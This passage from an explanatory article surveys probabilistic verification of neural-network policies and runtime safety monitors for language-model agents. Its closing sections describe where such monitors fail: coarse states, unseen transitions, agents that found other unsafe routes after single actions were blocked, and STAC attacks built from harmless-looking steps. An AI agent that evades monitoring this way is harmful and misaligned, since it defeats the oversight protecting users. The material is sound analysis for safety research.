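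If the bound is above the threshold, the program has to find out whether the policy or the coarse grouping is the cause. One real path to failure would show that the policy fails a reachability check, but it usually won't show that the probability of failure exceeds a threshold, because a single path may be very unlikely.

For the delivery robot that always drives, the most likely path to the stairs has a probability of 1.8%, which is not enough to reject the plan at a threshold of 2%. The two paths with one wasted step bring the total to 2.12%, so the three paths together are a counterexample. At a threshold of 2.15%, a counterexample would need five paths. If the failure probability is above the threshold, finitely many paths are always enough, but the number can be very large when the probability is close to the threshold or when every path is unlikely.

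A set of paths in the abstract graph can be a false alarm for any of these reasons:

- The system's rules make one of the paths impossible.
- The network would choose a different action somewhere on one of the paths.
- The paths are possible only from different starting states, so their probabilities don't add up.
- The system's rules would allow enough of the paths from a single starting state, but the network's choices don't.

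The last two occur only when probabilities are involved. Suppose a truck may start at position 2 or 7, both starts are in the same group, and the threshold is 5%. The program finds one path to failure with probability 4%, possible only from position 2, and another with probability 3%, possible only from position 7. The total of 7% exceeds the threshold but applies to neither start, so the program adds the condition "position ≤ 2" to separate them.

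The program has to allow for paths it hasn't collected yet before it calls this a false alarm. If the abstract failure probability is 7.5%, the uncollected paths account for 0.5%, so neither start's failure probability can exceed 4.5% with this adversary. If it is 9%, they account for 2%, so position 2 could reach 6% and the program has to collect more paths.

The program checks the system's rules first, because checking the network takes longer. At the end, it takes a shortcut: it selects one sufficiently probable set of paths and checks whether the network allows all of them from a common starting state. If the network doesn't, another set might have worked, so the program can overlook a real counterexample. It then refines the graph and continues, so the shortcut can slow the program but cannot produce a wrong verdict. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the program always ends with the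 correct answer. It must end because each refinement splits a group of states and the number of states is finite, though in the worst case every state ends up in its own group.

The same program can also find an interval for the failure probability. It starts with a threshold of zero, which it raises by 0.05 whenever it proves the policy unsafe and lowers by 0.05 whenever it proves the policy safe. It keeps the conditions found so far and stops when its lower and upper bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

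### Two policies that a reachability check cannot separate

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of a task and a policy, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. The tasks were versions of Blocksworld, the sliding-tile puzzle and a delivery problem called Transport, in which a truck that loads more than one package may drop it. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Some policies took the cost of moves into account. Some also had a filter that removed impossible actions before the network's choice took effect. The results include:

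| Task and policy | Neurons per layer | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignores costs | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2 h 6 min |
| 4 blocks, considers costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 19 min |
| 6 blocks, ignores costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 3 h 57 min |
| 8 blocks, ignores costs | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8 h 43 min |
| 4 blocks, ignores costs, filter | 32 | 0.19 to 1 | unfinished |
| Transport, all four policies | 16 or 32 | 0.10 to 1 | unfinished |

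A reachability check would reject the first two policies, since both can fail. With a threshold of 0.2, the first passes and the second doesn't. Given that threshold directly, the program took just under two hours to accept the first policy and about seven minutes to reject the second.

The program completed its analysis in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, the failure probability was at least 0.95, which is a clear result but little evidence of how well the method handles good policies. In the other six, the interval for the failure probability lay between 0.17 and 0.41. Of the 16 unfinished cases, ten ended with an interval from 0.1 to 1, which is too wide to show whether a policy meets a threshold of 0.2.

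All 32 policies were far from safe, with a proved failure probability of at least 10%. The lowest upper bound was 19%. These figures assume the worst starting state and the worst open choices, so a policy may do better in ordinary use. The experiments do not show how the method would perform on a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, for which a designer might set a threshold of 0.1%.

### Where the time goes

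Building the graph with probabilities took only slightly longer than building it without them, probably because each action has just a few possible outcomes.

Analysing counterexamples was often much slower. It took more than half the running time in six cases, and five of those ran out of time or memory. In eight cases, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths. For example, if every path has a probability of 0.001%, exceeding a threshold of 20% takes more than 20,000 paths.

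Policies with the filter were especially difficult, and the check did not finish for 9 of the 13. Without a filter, a network may select an impossible action, which stops the run. A run that stops before failing counts as safe, like the robot that never leaves the mail room. The filter makes training easier, but the solver has to work out which actions are possible as well as which one the network ranks highest.

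Raising the threshold gradually sometimes helped. For one Blocksworld policy with a filter, a direct check against a threshold of 0.5 hit the resource limits, but the gradual search proved in 34 minutes that the policy meets this threshold. Gradual search probably helps because a counterexample to a low threshold needs fewer paths, so the program can expose false alarms sooner.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general-purpose model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. These tools solved only one of the 32 cases, a Blocksworld policy that Storm analysed in 180 seconds and the new method in under 80. The tools were not designed for neural networks, and some cannot represent fractional neuron values, so the researchers had to round the networks first. A better translation might narrow the gap.

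### Policies that malfunction or choose at random

The Saarland method requires bounded integer variables. Bacci and Parker's method, which uses the boxes of states described earlier, handles continuous positions and speeds but considers only failures within a few steps.

In Bacci and Parker's 2020 experiments, every action had a probability of 0.2 of happening twice. A single starting state therefore leads to at most 128 possible runs over seven steps, and a program could add up the probabilities of those that fail. But there are infinitely many starting states, so Bacci and Parker calculate bounds on the network's outputs over a whole box of states. If the bounds show that the network chooses the same action throughout the box, they keep it. Otherwise, they split it in two.

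For a pendulum, this produced a map of starting angles and speeds with an upper bound on the failure probability in each region. The bound was zero in part of the map. The calculation covered seven steps, took about 50 minutes and needed up to 225,000 groups of states. For a pole on a cart, seven steps took about 30 minutes.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the method to policies that choose their actions at random. Such a policy might brake with probability 0.7 in one part of a box and 0.9 in another, so the model gives each action a range of probabilities, and the adversary may choose any value in that range. The program splits boxes until the ranges are narrow enough.

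The bounds in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* depend strongly on the shape of the groups, on how finely the program splits them, and on whether it saves time by merging new groups into earlier ones that contain them:

| Task | Steps | Highest upper bound | Lowest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Keep a car behind the one in front | 7 | 0.62 | 0.031 |
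| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Each row describes a single policy. With rectangular groups and merging, the program could show only that the ball stops bouncing within 20 steps with probability at most 63%. Without merging, the bound for rectangles fell to 0.6%, but the calculation took 91 minutes instead of 30. With octagons and merging, the program proved in 33 minutes that the ball never stops within 20 steps. For the car, the lowest bound took two and a half hours to compute, and the highest took half an hour. A designer with a threshold of 5% could accept the car's policy based on the lowest bound. The highest bound would not have shown whether the policy met the threshold, because this method produces only upper bounds.

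One formula in the paper is wrong as printed. The network turns its scores z into probabilities, so that action j has probability

e^(zⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

To find the highest probability of an action within a box, one can combine its highest score with the lowest score of every other action. The printed formula replaces each of those lowest scores with one minus that score. If two actions have scores fixed at 0 and −5, the first has a probability of 99.3%, but the formula gives it an "upper bound" of 0.25%. The bounds in the table are therefore valid only if the program used a correct formula.

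*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the inputs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks into small cells. A verification tool finds which actions a network might choose in each cell, and these become the choices in a Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the Markov chain for one stochastic policy without grouping states. This avoids false alarms from grouping, but it works only if the policy reaches few enough states to list.

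### Larger networks and networks with memory

The networks in the Saarland and Bacci–Parker experiments had at most three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The checkers also need the network's exact weights and a formal model of its surroundings, so they can't analyse a policy that is available only through an online service. Marzari and colleagues name scale as the main obstacle to checking whole runs. They add that there are no standard test problems for such checks, which makes it hard to compare methods.

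All these networks also choose an action from the current state alone. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next, so a checker has to determine which memories a real run could produce. An over-approximation of that set may include impossible memories and raise false alarms. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) runs the policy to collect memories that occur, then estimates how often the policy misbehaves, with a statistical bound on the error.

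Transformers, the networks behind language models, pose a further problem because they take a whole history of varying length as input, and their calculations don't split into the simple two-case neurons that these solvers rely on. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem.

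## What if the probabilities are wrong or learned from data?

A computed failure probability can be no more accurate than its inputs, which engineers have to measure or guess for a real machine. Plan A for the charging robot, for example, succeeds on 90% of attempts. If engineers know only that an attempt breaks the connector with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002, the plan's failure probability is between about 0.0006 and 0.0022. It stays below a threshold of 1% either way, but they can't tell whether it stays below 0.1%.

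In this plan, an error in the input causes an error of about the same size in the result, but long loops can greatly magnify errors. The space probe fails with probability 50% because its hourly chances of detecting a signal and of a fatal fault are both 0.00005. If the chance of a fault is really 0.0001, the failure probability is 67%, a change more than 3,000 times as large as the change in the input.

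### Intervals instead of numbers

An *interval Markov chain* gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability, and represents every Markov chain whose probabilities lie within these limits. Interval Markov decision processes set such limits for the transitions of each action. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a more general family of models that also allows other sets of distributions, and notes that PRISM and Storm support such models.

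A program then computes the failure probability for the worst case within the limits. Suppose these are the limits for driving across the slippery landing:

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Still on the landing | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Stairs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

To find the worst case, the program first gives each outcome its lowest probability, which uses up 0.90. It then assigns the remaining 0.10, starting with the most dangerous outcome, so the stairs get 0.02 more and the landing gets 0.08 more. The failure probability is then 0.03/0.88, or 3.4%. In the best case it is 1.04%. The engineers can therefore accept the plan at a threshold of 5% and reject it at 1%, but at 2% they need better measurements.

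The worst case also depends on whether the unknown probabilities can change during a run. Suppose a machine keeps trying to repair itself, and each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability strictly between 0 and 1. If that probability stays fixed, the machine is certain to succeed eventually. If it can change, it might start at 1/2 and halve with each attempt, which makes the chance of ever succeeding only about 71%. Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, uses this halving sequence to show that an algorithm has to treat the two cases separately when it checks whether success is certain in every model.

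### When an interval touches zero

A reachability check is still correct when the sizes of the nonzero probabilities are wrong, as long as engineers know which probabilities are nonzero. Suppose the gate across the staircase gives way with a probability between zero and one in a million per delivery. The robot can fall unless the true value is exactly zero, so a reachability check can't determine whether a fall is possible. A quantitative check can still show that the chance of a fall is at most one in a million per delivery, or 0.1% over a thousand deliveries.

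The answer can even depend on whether the interval includes its endpoint. If the engineers exclude zero but keep every value above it, the robot can fall in every remaining model, although the probability may be arbitrarily small. No experiment could distinguish this interval from one that includes zero. Sproston points out that adding the endpoints to an open interval barely affects computed probabilities but can allow a lowest probability that was always above zero to equal zero.

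An interval that starts at zero doesn't always allow zero, either. Suppose an action succeeds with a probability of at most 0.8, has no effect with a probability of at most 0.1, and otherwise fails. Even if the interval for failure is 0 to 0.3, the other two outcomes can't account for more than 0.9, so failure has a probability of at least 0.1. With closed intervals, a set of outcomes can be the support exactly when

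- their highest probabilities add up to at least one, and
- every outcome outside the set may have probability zero.

An action with n outcomes can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. Sproston's algorithms decide whether failure has probability zero or one, in some models or in all of them, without listing the sets.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *stable* if the lowest probability allowed for every possible transition is above zero. In a stable model, ordinary graph analysis still works, even for complicated requirements such as returning to base again and again. In an unstable model, the worst-case adversary can delete arrows from the graph, so the analysis becomes a game between the planner and the adversary, which is harder to solve.

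### Unknowns that affect several transitions

Intervals can exaggerate the danger when one unknown quantity affects several transitions. Suppose a misaligned wheel pulls a robot to the left by an unknown amount. The robot crosses one landing with stairs on its left, where it falls with probability u, and another with stairs on its right, where it falls with probability 0.03 − u. If u is between 0.01 and 0.02, so is the probability of falling at the second landing. Treating the two intervals separately gives a total failure probability between 2.0% and 4.0%. But a stronger pull raises the risk at the first landing and lowers it by the same amount at the second, so the true total is about 2.98% for every u in that range.

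A *parametric* model keeps this connection by writing the transition probabilities as formulas in a few unknown parameters. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) estimate such parameters from observed transitions and get substantially tighter limits than separate intervals give.

The formulas also show which measurements matter most. In plan A, adding 0.0001 to the chance of a break changes the result about 900 times as much as adding the same amount to the chance of a retry, so engineers should concentrate on measuring breaks. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, uses this kind of sensitivity analysis to learn models from less data. Badings also studies parameters that follow a probability distribution, as slipperiness might if it varied with the weather.

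Proof certificates can cover a whole range of parameter values too. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add the parameters to the state as quantities that never change. This turns the parametric model into an ordinary one with more variables, and existing kinds of certificate then apply. Suppose the robot mowing beside the ditch steps towards it with an unknown probability p below 0.5. The function

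B(x, p) = (p/(1 − p))^(10−x)

is a valid certificate for every such p, so the robot ever falls in with probability at most (p/(1 − p))^10. That is about one in a million if p is 0.2, and 1.7% if p is 0.4. A designer with a threshold of 1% can accept the plan for any p up to about 0.387.

Mallik and Žikelić's program searches for polynomial certificates. It divides the parameter values into a region where it can prove that the requirement holds, a region where it can prove that the requirement fails, and a remainder where it can prove neither. On three versions of a random walk, it classified at least 85% of the parameter values within two and a half minutes, using the faster of two solvers for each version.

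One of the paper's worked examples is wrong as printed, however. A point starts between 2 and 3, and its position changes at each step by a + u + w, where w is random between −0.75 and 0.25, u is an unknown constant between −0.25 and −0.125, and an adversary chooses a between 0 and 0.6. The paper presents a certificate from the program as proof that the point has at least a 10% chance of never passing 90. But if the adversary always chooses 0.6, the point rises by at least 0.1 per step on average and passes 90 with a probability above 99%. Either the program analysed a different model or it handles adversaries incorrectly, so the regions where it "proved the opposite" need checking.

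### Transitions that nobody has seen

Engineers often estimate probabilities by counting what happened in recorded runs, so an outcome that never occurred gets an estimated probability of zero. If plan A breaks the connector with probability 0.001 per attempt, there is a 97% chance that 30 attempts include no break. In that case, the learned chain has no arrow to "broken", and a reachability check on it reports that the plan cannot fail.

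Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from experience are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This makes the learned model easier to analyse, but it omits any transition that was never observed.

Kueffner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of partial knowledge that can fill this gap. In the *grey-box* setting, engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the *black-box* setting, they don't know which transitions are possible, but they know a positive lower limit for every nonzero probability. With neither kind of knowledge, they can't tell whether a transition they have never observed is impossible or just rare.

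If a program knows a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities, it can use some of its runs to find all the transitions. By the 3/n rule for simulated runs, it needs to try an action about 300 times to see a particular outcome with 95% confidence if the limit is 1%, and about 3 million times if the limit is one in a million.

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known. In one calculation, its program also gives each of these transitions a probability of at least 10⁻⁵, so that the worst case cannot reduce any of them to zero. This minimum is an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

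The method in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) does not need such knowledge, but it guarantees safety only one step at a time. It could show, for example, with 95% confidence, that from at least 99% of the safe region the system has at least a 99.9% chance of still being safe after the next step. The 99% is a share of the region's volume, so a system that spent most of its time in the other 1% could still be very dangerous.

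### Smoothing

A common way to avoid estimated zeros is *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a constant, often 1, to the count for every permitted transition. Suppose 30 attempts to charge a robot produce 27 successes, 3 retries and no breaks. The same data then give these results:

| Added to each count | Estimated failure probability | Can the plan fail? | At most 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | yes |
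| 0.01 | 0.04% | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3.4% | yes | no |

Any positive smoothing constant makes failure possible in the model, even if the real connector can't break. Engineers who run a reachability check on a smoothed model therefore learn only which transitions they allowed when they set up the smoothing. The result of the threshold check here also depends on the constant, which has nothing to do with the robot.

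Some algorithms need every state in the estimated chain to be able to reach every other. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) guarantees this by smoothing its estimates so that every transition probability is positive.

*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that smoothing gives the best predictions, on average, if the true probabilities come from a particular distribution, which the constant determines. Adding 1 means assuming that all combinations of probabilities were equally likely before anyone collected data. For the charger, this would mean an average chance of one in three that an attempt breaks the connector, which few engineers would believe. With no breaks in 30 attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a break is at most 9.5% per attempt. An interval model can use this limit directly.

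### A learned model of a household agent

Smoothing has a large effect on a recent safety monitor for *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as using a software tool or moving a robot. Nobody can write down the probabilities of such an agent's actions in every situation. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, which they revised in 2026, learn a small Markov chain from the agent's runs instead:

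1. Experts choose a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "it has been away for at least ten minutes". Each combination of answers is a state of the chain.
2. A program records runs of the agent, counts the moves between states, and adds 1 to the count for every move that the experts consider possible.
3. PRISM computes, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.
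4. While the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below a limit θ.

The monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. With θ at 0.9, it intervenes when the predicted failure probability exceeds 10%. A reachability check would correspond to θ = 1, and the monitor would intervene wherever the model contained any route to an unsafe state.

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

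| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the original task completion, doing better on both measures than halting with θ at 0.5. The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

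Much of that last reduction came from stopping the agent. Without a monitor, almost every run ended either unsafely or with the task completed. Under the strictest rule, only about 13% ended in either of these ways. Halting 87% of runs at random would have reduced unsafe behaviour by 87%, leaving about 5.3% of runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. ProbGuard did better than that, so its predictions carried some information.

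Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor gave a warning beforehand in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, and the earliest came 15.84 seconds ahead. Raising θ to 0.7 produced a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor then also gave a warning in every safe run.

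### How far can the learned chain be trusted?

ProbGuard has a rule for how many runs it needs to estimate the chance of staying safe to within a chosen margin of error. The number grows with the square of a *conditioning number*, which measures how much the chain magnifies small errors, as the space probe's long loop did. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs, far more than the 30 they used.

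The driving model is even more demanding, because the car stays in the same state for over 99.9% of steps. With smoothing, its conditioning number is between 10 million and 100 million, and the required number of runs is impractical. Wang and Wei therefore used unsmoothed frequencies there, which lowers the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs but gives unseen transitions a probability of zero. They again used only 30 runs, so the statistical guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, although they are still evidence that the monitor can help.

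The guarantee would be fairly weak even with enough runs. With a margin of 0.1, an agent with a predicted 95% chance of staying safe could have only an 85% chance. Smoothing also may not help with a danger that never occurred in the recorded runs. The printed algorithm includes only states from those runs, so if no run became unsafe, the model has no unsafe state to which smoothing could add a transition.

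The most serious assumption is that a few hand-chosen conditions capture everything that affects what the agent does next. Suppose that when the agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on, it stays away for 2 minutes half the time and 12 minutes the other half. In the state "stove on, away for less than ten minutes", the learned chain always predicts a 50% chance that the agent will exceed the limit, but an agent still away after three minutes is certain to exceed it. With θ at 0.3, the monitor would not intervene even in the ninth minute. More runs wouldn't help, because the state doesn't record how long the agent has been away.

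Adding a countdown to the state would fix this problem, and ProbGuard's driving version has one for traffic rules with deadlines. But the experts have to think of every such detail, and Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of conditions. The chain also describes how the agent behaved without the monitor, so its predictions may be wrong once a warning changes the agent's behaviour.

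### Other checks on language-model agents

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies of ways to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour. They consider *runtime monitoring*, which watches an agent while it works, the most mature way to enforce safety. ProbGuard is an example. A monitor can check a run against a rule without knowing all the agent's possible states. AgentSpec, for instance, checks the agent's actions against rules that people have written. According to the survey, the guarantees from such monitors cover only single steps or short periods.

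Blocking dangerous actions one by one may not make the whole task safe, so counting only blocked actions can mislead a monitor's designer. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

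Formal checks also need a precise statement of what counts as unsafe. Language models can translate English instructions into a formal planning language, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations had the right meaning. A dangerous plan could pass a check based on a wrong translation, even if the probabilities were accurate.

The evidence for all these methods is limited. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Their survey's main example of successful monitoring is the 65.37% reduction from ProbGuard's household experiment.

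What a monitor can detect also depends on what it records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked recorded runs from two collections of agent tests against rules about sequences of actions. One collection, STAC, contains attacks in which every action looks harmless but the sequence causes harm, and these succeed more than 90% of the time. The study found that the contents of the recordings mattered as much as the expressiveness of the rule language. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule against sending confidential files outside a company if its records don't show which files are confidential.
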